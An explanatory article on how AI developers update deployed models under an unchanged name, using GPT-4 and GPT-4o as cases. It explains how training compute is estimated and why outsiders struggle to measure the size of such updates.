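# Same-name updates to deployed AI models and the traceability of their training compute

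## What a model name covers and how training compute is counted

A same-name update changes the weights of a deployed AI model but not its product name. The weights (or parameters) are the numbers inside a neural network, often hundreds of billions of them, and training is the process that sets them. OpenAI made such updates to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers still do this. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, both in ChatGPT and in the interface that programmers use, without renaming the model.

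Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators and researchers use it as a rough indicator of a model's likely capability because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can calculate fairly easily. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this reasoning, though they also call compute "an imperfect proxy". Updates complicate its use because a compute figure applies to one set of weights, while a product name can cover several sets in succession.

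### From a name to a set of weights

An application that uses GPT-4o specifies the model in the "model" field of every request it sends to OpenAI's servers. The field can contain an alias such as gpt-4o, which the model's developer can point to different weights at different times. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o* documentation, this alias pointed to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The longer name identifies a dated snapshot, a version that has a date in its identifier and that users can normally expect not to change. OpenAI listed two other snapshots of GPT-4o, from May and November 2024, so the alias did not point to the newest one.

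A snapshot is based on a checkpoint, which is a set of weights saved at some point in training. Developers save checkpoints throughout a training run and release only a few, so most checkpoints never get a public name.

The server's reply also has a "model" field. In *The chat completion object*, a copy of an older edition of OpenAI's interface reference, the sample reply includes the full dated name, so a programmer who logs such replies has a record of which snapshot answered. In OpenAI's current reference, the sample request and reply both contain the name gpt-6-astra, with no date. Some aliases never had a dated name to look up. OpenAI offered chatgpt-4o-latest as a pointer to whichever GPT-4o snapshot ChatGPT was running at the time, and the only snapshot listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* documentation is chatgpt-4o-latest.

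Other companies use different naming rules, and similar-looking names can work in opposite ways without the names showing it. Anthropic's older aliases moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, as Anthropic's *Models overview* explained in 2025. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is still an alias of this kind, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, and any new weights must ship under a new identifier.

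### What can change while the name stays

Some changes to a deployed model involve no training. A developer can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) or alter an inference setting such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model ID fixed but warns that the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that users may notice small differences. Such changes are not same-name updates, because the weights stay the same, but they can look like one from outside. OpenAI's API has a "system fingerprint" field that represents the configuration behind the model and helps users notice when it changes, but OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

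Post-training normally takes more compute than that, but still little compared with the original run. It consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. Post-training starts from a base model, which has been pre-trained on a very large body of text. A base model can continue a passage but has not been trained to follow instructions, which is why OpenAI steers most customers away from the base models it sells.

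A developer can also go back to the base model and continue pre-training it on a large amount of new data, with the same objective of predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer then has to repeat at least some of the post-training to turn the result into an assistant.

The largest same-name update replaces the base model. Nothing technical prevents this, because the name is an entry in a lookup table that the developer controls.

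### The formula

For many large language models a very short formula gives a usable estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6PD

In the approximation C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of 6. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2P operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about 4P operations, bringing the total to about 6P per token.

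The estimate holds for dense transformers, the version of the standard language-model architecture that uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, or experts. For these models, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts only the active experts, as described on its methods page, *Estimation*. According to OpenAI, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of about 23.

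The 6P figure is also accurate only when the context is short relative to the model's width, which is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. The figure leaves out part of the cost of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the context. Under the approximations Kaplan and colleagues use, the ratio of this missing cost to the 6P figure is the context length divided by twelve times the width. For a model with 200 billion parameters and a width of 12,288, the missing cost is about 6% of the 6P figure at a context of 8,192 tokens, which is tolerable, but 87% at 128,000 tokens.

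The European Commission recommends the same formula for "some dense large language models". Its footnote on what counts as large compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's number of parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compare it with the model's width. Taken literally, the footnote would count a toy model with a million parameters as large at a context of 128,000 tokens. This looks like a mistake, and width is the better comparison to use when estimating the compute of long-context training.

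(There is a smaller disagreement about what P includes. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, while DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 counted everything, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the consequences. At hundreds of billions of parameters the embeddings come to a percent or so of the total and the choice hardly matters.)

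### One model, four sizes of update

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 2×10¹¹ parameters on 1.5×10¹³ tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer then changes the model but keeps its name.

| Change | Tokens trained on | Update compute (FLOP) | Share of original run |
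|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or settings | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tuning | 10¹⁰ | 1.2×10²² | 0.07% |
| Continued pre-training | 2×10¹² | 2.4×10²⁴ | 13% |
| New base model, same size and data | 1.5×10¹³ | 1.8×10²⁵ | 100% |

These figures can be converted into machine time, because compute also equals the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they reach. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. At 40%, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about 26 days for the original run, three and a half days for the continued pre-training, and 25 minutes for the tuning.

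So the difference between a small update and a large one is enormous in absolute terms, but it is hard to see from outside because the uncertainty about the original run is larger than either update. The Commission accepts developers' own estimates if they are accurate to within 30%, a margin larger than the 13% in the table. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Epoch AI's best confidence grade, "Confident", means that the true value lies within a factor of three either way, and GPT-4 falls in its lowest grade, where the factor is 31. Estimating two versions separately and subtracting one from the other would yield mostly noise. To learn the size of an update, an outsider needs evidence about the update itself, such as how many tokens it used, or how many chips it ran on and for how long.

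When such details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models with known compute and finds the compute that would produce the unknown model's scores. This is reasonable for comparing separate models of similar algorithmic efficiency, but it could be badly misleading for updates. Tuning on 10¹⁰ well-chosen tokens can raise a score, and the curve would attribute the gain to a much longer training run.

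### Reinforcement learning and the tokens nobody keeps

The tuning row in the table assumes that the training tokens already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate them, which takes one forward pass, or about 2P operations, per token. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, the total is 8P operations per token instead of the 6P in the simple formula.

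Usually the gap is wider, because developers discard some of the attempts. Suppose the model in the example generates 10¹¹ tokens of attempted answers and the developer trains on the best tenth. Training on those 10¹⁰ tokens takes 1.2×10²² FLOP, as before, but generating all the attempts takes 4×10²². The total is 5.2×10²² FLOP, more than four times an estimate based only on the size of the final training set. The European Commission counts discarded samples of non-public synthetic data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. It does not require developers to include compute used to train a separate reward model (the model that scores the answers) or to run evaluations.

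Generation can also change the order of the ladder. If the same model generated 10¹³ tokens during reinforcement learning, that alone would take 4×10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 2.4×10²⁴ for continued pre-training. Describing an update as "only post-training" therefore identifies the method without limiting how much compute it could have used.

### Chains and branches

The cumulative compute of a model's latest version, meaning the compute for all the training that contributed to its weights from pre-training on, depends on where each update began, so even a complete list of updates with the compute of each is not enough to calculate it. In a chain, the developer trains the previous version further, so every version inherits the training of all the versions before it. With branches, the developer redoes the post-training from the same base model each time, perhaps with better data, and the earlier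 versions contribute nothing to the weights of the later ones.

Suppose a base model took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train and the developer makes four releases under one name, each with 4×10²³ FLOP of post-training. If each release is trained from the previous one, in a chain, their cumulative compute is 9.4, 9.8, 10.2 and 10.6 ×10²⁴ FLOP, and the third release passes 10²⁵. If each is instead a separate branch from the base model, the figure is 9.4×10²⁴ for every release, however many there are. The developer uses 10.6×10²⁴ FLOP in total in both cases, and the name and release dates are the same. The knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, can also be the same for all eight versions, because neither procedure requires newer pre-training text.

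A model's history can combine the two. A developer might return to the base model but train it on answers generated by the previous release. The European Commission would then count the compute used to generate those answers, but not the compute used to train the model that generated them. A developer might also average the weights of several versions, in which case the training compute of all of them counts. Epoch AI includes any pretrained base model's compute in a model's total and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but this does not settle which fine-tuning runs to add together. Deciding that requires knowing the model's lineage, which generally only the developer knows. OpenAI described part of its procedure after it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

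Any same-name update raises the questions of how much further training it involved and whether anyone outside the company can tell. It also raises the question of whether the developer had to report its compute again, and to whom.

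## GPT-4's dated snapshots, 2023–2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without disclosing its training compute. The GPT-4 Technical Report also omitted the parameter count, hardware, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore have neither P nor D for the formula. Epoch AI estimates about 2×10²⁵ FLOP but gives this estimate its lowest confidence grade, so the true figure could lie anywhere from about 6×10²³ to 6×10²⁶.

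### Five snapshots

Over the next thirteen months OpenAI released four more snapshots in the main GPT-4 line. It also sold variants of some of them, such as gpt-4-32k-0613, which has a longer context window, and gpt-4-1106-vision-preview, which accepts images. The table omits these variants.

| Snapshot | Released | Main change, according to OpenAI | Stated knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | Original release | September 2021 |
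| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | Function calling | September 2021 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | "Next generation": newer knowledge, longer context, lower price | April 2023 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 25 January 2024 | Fewer unfinished tasks, fix for a text bug | December 2023 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | Image input in the main model | December 2023 |

OpenAI's *Models* page listed most of these cutoffs in February 2024. By then the page no longer included the March 2023 snapshot, but Microsoft's *gpt-4* catalogue entry gives that snapshot's cutoff as September 2021.

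According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company fine-tuned the June 2023 snapshot to recognise when a request needs an outside function, such as one that sends an email, and to reply with that function's inputs in a structured format. On 27 June OpenAI moved the alias gpt-4 to the new snapshot, which switched every application that used the alias. Customers who wanted the old weights had to request gpt-4-0314 by name.

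OpenAI announced a bigger change in November but did not explain how it was made. The company presented gpt-4-1106-preview as a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens, compared with 8,192 for standard GPT-4. Input cost a third as much as before, and output cost half as much.

The January update was narrower. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) says that the new snapshot completes tasks such as code generation more thoroughly. OpenAI wanted to reduce "laziness", where the model leaves a task unfinished, and also fixed a bug affecting non-English text.

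OpenAI called the April model "majorly improved" in a post that the news report *OpenAI Enhances GPT-4 Turbo Model for API and ChatGPT, Including Visual Input* (2024) reproduces. Developers could now send text and images to one model instead of needing separate ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4 model for ChatGPT and via API* (2024) reports a 1.3% gain on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects.

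Only some of these steps were same-name updates. The alias gpt-4 still pointed to the June 2023 snapshot in February 2024, and the Turbo snapshots had their own alias, gpt-4-turbo-preview. So GPT-4 had one update under its own name, in June 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had two, in January and April 2024. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, which changed the name, has the most visible signs of new training.

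OpenAI's announcements contain no compute figure for any of the later snapshots. Its *Changelog* covers each Turbo release in a line or so, and Microsoft, which also sells access to the models, writes under "Training time" that the provider has not supplied the information. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 Turbo a separate score of 125 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 122 for the original GPT-4. The score measures performance rather than training compute, and it is unclear which weights it belongs to, because Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)* page lists a release date of 25 January 2024, when OpenAI released the next snapshot.

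The older snapshots can no longer be tested through OpenAI's interface. A user's post in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* dates the shutdown of both preview snapshots to 26 March 2026. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, from the automation software company Make, gives the same date for them and for gpt-4-0314. Make also warned customers that existing workflows might still display the old model's name while running on GPT-4.1.

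### The June 2023 update and the prime numbers

By July 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and a study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5, using the default system prompt and a low temperature of 0.1.

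In one task, the models were told to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. The results differ between versions of the paper. In the first version, all 500 test numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. In the latest version, the researchers added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, though a table elsewhere in that version gives the June figure as 49.6%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

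For the coding task, Chen and colleagues took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and submitted GPT-4's replies to the site without editing them. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found changed behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. A model can have a capability and not display it for a given prompt. In their account, capabilities come from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models. Developers never repeat it, but they fine-tune models regularly and cheaply, which can bring out or suppress capabilities. Behaviour should therefore vary a good deal between snapshots even where capabilities stay about the same.

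The coding result was easier to explain. The June snapshot had begun to put formatting marks around its code that make chat windows display it as code, and the LeetCode judge rejected anything that was not pure code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct. The latest version of the paper includes that check, and with the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70% between the two snapshots. That is nine more problems out of fifty, which is weak evidence of improvement but not a decline. The formatting change was still a nuisance for anyone whose software ran the model's output directly.

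They objected that the test set for the prime-number task contained only primes, so it could not distinguish a model that checks whether a number is prime from one that always answers "prime". They then tested the models on 500 composites. The March GPT-4 almost always called these prime and the June GPT-4 almost always called them composite, while the GPT-3.5 snapshots showed the reverse pattern. They concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and were "equally awful" at the task.

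Narayanan and Kapoor also denied that the March snapshot's long answers contained real working. Its answer for 19,997 lists the primes up to 139 as divisors to check, then ends with the claim that none of them divides the number, with no division in between. Chen and colleagues, however, inspected eight such answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that the line between carrying out the procedure and pretending to is unclear.

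The March snapshot scored 84% in the latest version of the study, well above chance. The choice of composites mostly explains why this seems to contradict the claim that the snapshot was guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues sampled all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have a prime factor below 30. Many can be recognized by their last digit. A rule that called every even number and every multiple of five composite, and everything else prime, would score about 84% on such a test, the same as GPT-4 in March. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the rule, but the score isn't evidence that it used a better method. The June score is even easier to explain, because the snapshot called nearly every number composite, including 499 of the 500 composites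 and 488 of the 500 primes.

Narayanan and Kapoor did reproduce one change between March and June, which was that the new snapshot no longer followed the instruction to think step by step. The average answer to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to four. The same thing happened in a harder test that Chen and colleagues added later, with 500 questions about how many "happy numbers" fall in a given interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. But the March snapshot scored only 27.0% without the step-by-step instruction, so most of the drop is what one would expect if the model simply stopped writing out its working.

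This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reading, but Chen and colleagues did not search for a prompt that would make the June snapshot work through the happy numbers again, so their data cannot show that it still could. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor summed up their position as no evidence of capability degradation, which is weaker than evidence that nothing was lost, and said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability.

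Narayanan and Kapoor did not know whether OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save computing costs, as was rumoured, but they were sure that the study offered no evidence of it. OpenAI denied the rumour, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it. On 20 July OpenAI added a note to its June announcement saying that most of its evaluation metrics had improved but that some tasks might get worse, which was why it let customers stay on a fixed version. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, also doubted the decline and thought that the lack of release notes might be the bigger story.

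### Why a reversal says little about compute

A very small change can reverse the answers of a model that is guessing, so a fall from 97.6% to 2.4% does not necessarily mean that the model changed drastically.

Suppose a model cannot tell whether a number is prime and gives "prime" a probability of 60% and "composite" 40%. Low temperature exaggerates that preference. A temperature of 0.1 raises the odds, 1.5 to 1, to the tenth power, which makes them about 58 to 1, so the model answers "prime" 98% of the time. If tuning then shifts the underlying probabilities to 40% and 60%, the model answers "composite" 98% of the time. Its accuracy on a set of primes drops from 98% to 2%, even though its knowledge of arithmetic has not changed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a few more questions about primes in one model's fine-tuning data, and about composites in another's, could account for the difference.

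Formatting can have an equally large effect. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to give yes-or-no answers inside square brackets for 200 research abstracts. Compliance fell from 99.5% with the March snapshot to 0.5% with the June snapshot, apparently because the June snapshot began its answers with a capital letter. In another test, a program that used GPT-4 to look up answers in Wikipedia went from 1.2% correct to 37.8%. The program required a fixed format and could not read some of the March snapshot's answers, including correct ones. Neither change can be used to estimate how much training took place between the snapshots.

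The two snapshots scored similarly on tasks that depended less on format. GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while its score on visual puzzles rose by about two percentage points. The change in exam score understates how much its answers changed, since 12.2% of them differed between the snapshots.

The size of a behavioural change therefore does not measure the amount of training behind it. An update as small as the tuning in the worked example, 0.07% of the original run, could plausibly produce all of these reversals, and so could a much larger one. Statistical tests can establish that the weights behind an interface have changed, but not how much training changed them.

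### What the later cutoffs add

A later knowledge cutoff is better evidence of further training, because a model cannot learn about events in 2022 from text that ends in 2021. The March and June 2023 snapshots have the same stated cutoff, which fits OpenAI's description of the June update as fine-tuning, but more training on old text would also leave the date unchanged. The cutoff moved forward by 19 months in November and by another eight in January 2024. If those dates are right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo on new data at least twice.

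The dates need some checking, because a model's own account of its cutoff is unreliable. Microsoft told customers that the November model was "definitely trained with data up to April 2023" but would usually answer "September 2021" when asked. OpenAI's announcement of the January snapshot gave no cutoff. In the forum thread *The latest GPT 4 preview doesn't seem to be updated to Dec 2023*, a user was "pretty sure" that OpenAI's documentation had first given April 2023 and that someone had later edited it. The user told the model that its cutoff was December 2023 and asked about Bob Barker, an American television host who had died in August 2023. The model had no record of his death. One missed event is weak evidence against a December cutoff, since training data tends to cover the last months before a cutoff thinly. A stated cutoff may therefore overstate a model's knowledge of the period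 just before it.

Even a correct cutoff date does not show how many new tokens OpenAI used. It also does not show whether OpenAI continued pre-training the original base model or trained a new one from scratch.

GPT-4 Turbo's lower price and longer context are weak evidence at best that it had a new base model. The lower price could reflect a new, smaller model, but OpenAI attributed it to having "optimized its performance", which could also mean cheaper ways of running the old one. Developers can also extend an existing model's context with further training.

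Timing is more informative for the January snapshot. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 Turbo Preview gives a cutoff of 1 December 2023, only 55 days before the release. If pre-training a model of this kind takes months, OpenAI can hardly have started from scratch after that date. It more likely continued from existing weights or added recent text near the end of a longer run.

The possible amounts of compute still differ widely. If OpenAI had continued pre-training the original model with 13% of its original compute, as in the worked example, the update would have taken about 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch AI's central estimate. A new base model of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, would have taken about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and a smaller one correspondingly less.

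## GPT-4o's dated snapshots and its moving ChatGPT version, 2024–2026

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. From August 2024, the name covered two lines of releases. Developers got dated snapshots through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, while ChatGPT ran a version that OpenAI replaced every few months without giving it a date. The clearest sign of new training comes from an update to the ChatGPT version, which also has the least public documentation.

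### The split in August 2024

On 6 August 2024 OpenAI released gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model reply reliably in a format the developer specifies. Six days later the company announced that ChatGPT had been running a new GPT-4o since the previous week, but declined to say what had changed. Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) quotes OpenAI as calling the new version "an improvement to GPT-4o and not a new frontier model". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT users tended to prefer it, but the company was still working out how to measure and describe such differences in detail.

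In the same note, OpenAI said its team was "adding good data, removing bad data" and trying new research methods. Removing examples from a dataset does not change weights that have already learned from them, so a developer who wants the benefit has to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later training. This suggests that OpenAI redid at least some of the post-training from an earlier checkpoint, rather than only training the latest version further. This evidence is thin, and the note gives no amounts.

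On 15 August OpenAI gave developers access to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. The technology news site Neowin (2024) reported that the company still recommended the dated snapshot for most API use and offered the alias for testing its latest improvements to chat. The alias later became more expensive than ordinary GPT-4o, at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10.

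Schmalbach noted in *OpenAI Forks GPT-4 into Separate ChatGPT and API Models* that the plain alias gpt-4o still pointed to the May snapshot at the time. By July 2026 it pointed to the August one, so OpenAI must have switched it at some point, which changed the weights for every application that used the alias. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the switch.

| Date | Released in | What OpenAI disclosed | Fixed identifier |
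|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | API | "Fastest and most affordable flagship model" | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |
| 6 August 2024 | API | Structured Outputs | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 |
| 12 August 2024 | ChatGPT | Users tend to prefer it | None |
| 3 September 2024 | ChatGPT | Better use of uploaded files and memory | None |
| 20 November 2024 | API | "Newest model" in the series | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
| 20 November 2024 | ChatGPT | More natural writing, better work with files | None |
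| 29 January 2025 | ChatGPT | Newer training data; better at images, maths and science; more emoji | None |
| 27 March 2025 | ChatGPT, chatgpt-4o-latest | Better at instructions and coding; fewer emoji | None, but OpenAI promised one |
| 25 April 2025 | ChatGPT | Better at science and maths, more proactive; withdrawn four days later | None |
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT | Retirement of GPT-4o | n/a |

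OpenAI gives no compute figure for any of these releases in its changelog or release notes, and none of the GPT-4o entries there mentions a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests). In its June 2025 note on o3-pro, by contrast, OpenAI stated that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to o3's system card. A similar sentence in the GPT-4o notes would have let outsiders identify which updates kept the underlying model.

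The headings in the release notes do not reliably show what kind of change took place. The entry "Improvements to GPT-4o", dated 27 March 2025, announced a new snapshot, while "Improvement to GPT-4o", dated 12 May 2025, described an edit to the system instructions so that ChatGPT would use its image generator when asked for a picture. The table omits the May change because it involved no training.

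### A faster snapshot in November 2024

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in both ChatGPT and the API on 20 November 2024. According to TestingCatalog (2024), a site that follows new AI products, the ChatGPT version was a different model from the new API snapshot. If that is right, the name and date together did not identify a single set of weights.

Outside testers soon found that the November API snapshot produced roughly 180 tokens per second, compared with around 80 for the August snapshot, and did worse on two tests. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT’s latest model may be a regression in performance* reports that the score fell from 51% to 39% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 78% to 69% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The testers concluded that the November snapshot was probably a smaller model. Since OpenAI had not cut the price, they advised developers not to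 switch without careful testing.

This would matter a good deal for compute, because ordinary tuning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. To get a smaller model, OpenAI would have had to either train a new one, replacing the base model, or cut down the old one and then restore its performance with more training.

Epoch AI's results don't show the same drop. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* gives 49% and its *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* gives 48%. The score on the hardest MATH problems fell from 53% to 50%, while the score on Epoch AI's combined index rose from 127 to 129. The two groups may have used different prompts or rules for reading the answers. Such differences were enough to produce large swings in the 2023 tests of GPT-4.

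The speed is also weak evidence. The testers observed that OpenAI's models often run faster on launch day, probably because the company sets aside extra capacity, though they had never seen speed double. OpenAI can also speed up a model without retraining it. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated in its changelog that the weights were unchanged. Still, similar scores do not rule out a smaller model, because a small model with better training can match a larger one. It remains unclear whether OpenAI replaced the base model in November 2024.

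### January 2025: seven months of newer data

OpenAI said that the update of 29 January 2025 extended GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The company also reported better image understanding and gains on several benchmarks, without giving the scores, and warned that the model now used more emoji.

The new cutoff is much better evidence of training than the emoji are. A developer can get more emoji by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which takes no training compute, or by a little tuning on examples that contain them. Neither method would teach the model who won Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, which a model whose training data ends in November 2023 could only guess or look up. A correct answer in ChatGPT is weak evidence of training unless web search is off, but OpenAI attributed the newer knowledge to "a fresher training data set". If that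 is accurate, OpenAI changed the model's weights by training on text from after November 2023.

The Decoder noted at the time that the updated model had not yet appeared in the developer documentation, and OpenAI's changelog has no entry for it. In 2026 OpenAI's page for chatgpt-4o-latest still gave the knowledge cutoff as 1 October 2023. The alias was supposed to follow ChatGPT's version, so that date and June 2024 cannot both have been right. Most likely, nobody updated the page. A researcher who relied on it would have missed the June 2024 cutoff, the clearest public sign of new training in GPT-4o's history.

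There is a smaller discrepancy about the starting point. OpenAI described the update as an extension from November 2023, but its documentation for GPT-4o gives 1 October 2023. OpenAI may have stated the month imprecisely, or one of the ChatGPT updates between August and November 2024 may have added a few weeks of data without an announcement, in which case OpenAI refreshed the data twice. A one-month gap is too small to show which explanation is right.

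#### Three ways to reach June 2024

OpenAI could have continued pre-training the existing base model on a mix of newer and older text, then repeated some of the post-training. It could have trained a new base model from scratch on a more recent dataset. Or it could have taught the model recent facts only during post-training, using examples that mention them.

The difference in compute between these is huge. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the proportions from the worked example in the first section gives roughly:

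- 2.5×10²² FLOP for new facts in post-training
- 5×10²⁴ FLOP for continued pre-training
- 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP for a new base model of the same size

The last figure is 1,500 times the first. These figures illustrate scale and are not estimates of what OpenAI did. Post-training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning could take far more compute than the first figure.

As with GPT-4 Turbo, the cutoff date is not enough to work out a token count for any of the three. A developer could move a model's cutoff to June 2024 by training it on ten billion tokens of recent news, or on two trillion tokens with only a small recent portion. Developers who continue pre-training often mix in a lot of older text so that the model retains what it learned earlier. So even a perfect estimate of how much the world published in those seven months would not reveal how many tokens OpenAI used.

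Closer testing of the model's knowledge could have narrowed the possibilities slightly. If ChatGPT's new version had known about many minor events from the spring of 2024, such as provincial by-elections, post-training would have been an unlikely explanation, since few developers would write tuning examples about them. That result would have fitted continued pre-training and a new base model equally well. The other improvements OpenAI listed do not help, because any of the three procedures could produce better maths and image analysis.

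OpenAI had seven months, which was enough time to train a completely new base model, post-train it and test it. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would need about eight weeks to perform 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Timing is therefore uninformative here, unlike for GPT-4 Turbo's January 2024 snapshot.

Epoch AI faced the same uncertainty when it broke down OpenAI's compute spending for 2024. It used a range of 1×10²⁵ to 5×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o itself. For a group of other models, "primarily updates of GPT-4o", it assumed between 1% and 100% of GPT-4o's base compute. Even with access to financial reporting, this specialist group could not narrow the range to less than a factor of a hundred. The range is not specific to the January update, since the examples Epoch AI names are products built on GPT-4o, such as its image generator and SearchGPT, but the analysis does cover releases up to the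 end of March 2025.

### March 2025 and the dated version that never came

OpenAI announced the next update in a short post on X on 27 March 2025, saying the model was better at following detailed instructions and solving complex technical problems, had more intuition and creativity, and used fewer emoji. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, found this a frustrating way to announce a significant upgrade. The new version had just taken second place, behind Gemini 2.5, on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Yet the latest entry in OpenAI's changelog was a week old and concerned audio models. LM Arena added a date to the alias when listing the version, because the alias alone could have referred to any of several models.

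OpenAI's release notes have a fuller entry for the same day. It lists simpler code for web pages, programs that compile and run more consistently, and closer adherence to the output format a user requests. It includes nothing about training data or a new cutoff.

The coding gains were larger. On Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Jan 2025)* lists a score of 27%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Mar 2025)* lists 45%. Well-chosen tuning on programming tasks might have produced this gain without much compute, but OpenAI did not disclose its methods.

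OpenAI made the new version available through chatgpt-4o-latest and promised to bring the improvements to "a dated model in the API in the coming weeks". Willison welcomed the promised dated model because the alias tended to change without warning and was risky to build software on.

OpenAI apparently never released the promised snapshot. Its changelog through mid-March 2026 lists no dated general-purpose GPT-4o model after the November 2024 one, only specialised variants for speech and search. In November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements included only two snapshots under "GPT-4o", from August and November 2024; the company had scheduled the May 2024 snapshot for an earlier shutdown. These lists do not quite prove that there was no later snapshot, but one that developers could use should appear in at least one of them.

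OpenAI may never have released a dated copy of the March version because GPT-4.1 came out so soon afterward. It became available to developers on 14 April 2025, 18 days after the March update, and OpenAI advertised better instruction following and coding, the same two areas as the March update. With a newer model on sale, a dated copy of the March version would have had little commercial purpose. This is a guess from the timing, as the changelog does not connect the two. Whatever the reason, the March weights are harder to trace because they never got a fixed identifier.

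### Five records for one name

Epoch AI's database has separate model records for five versions of GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024 and January and March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives the original release an index score of 128, so the three dated snapshots scored within two points of each other. The two 2025 versions have results on only one or two benchmarks each and no index score.

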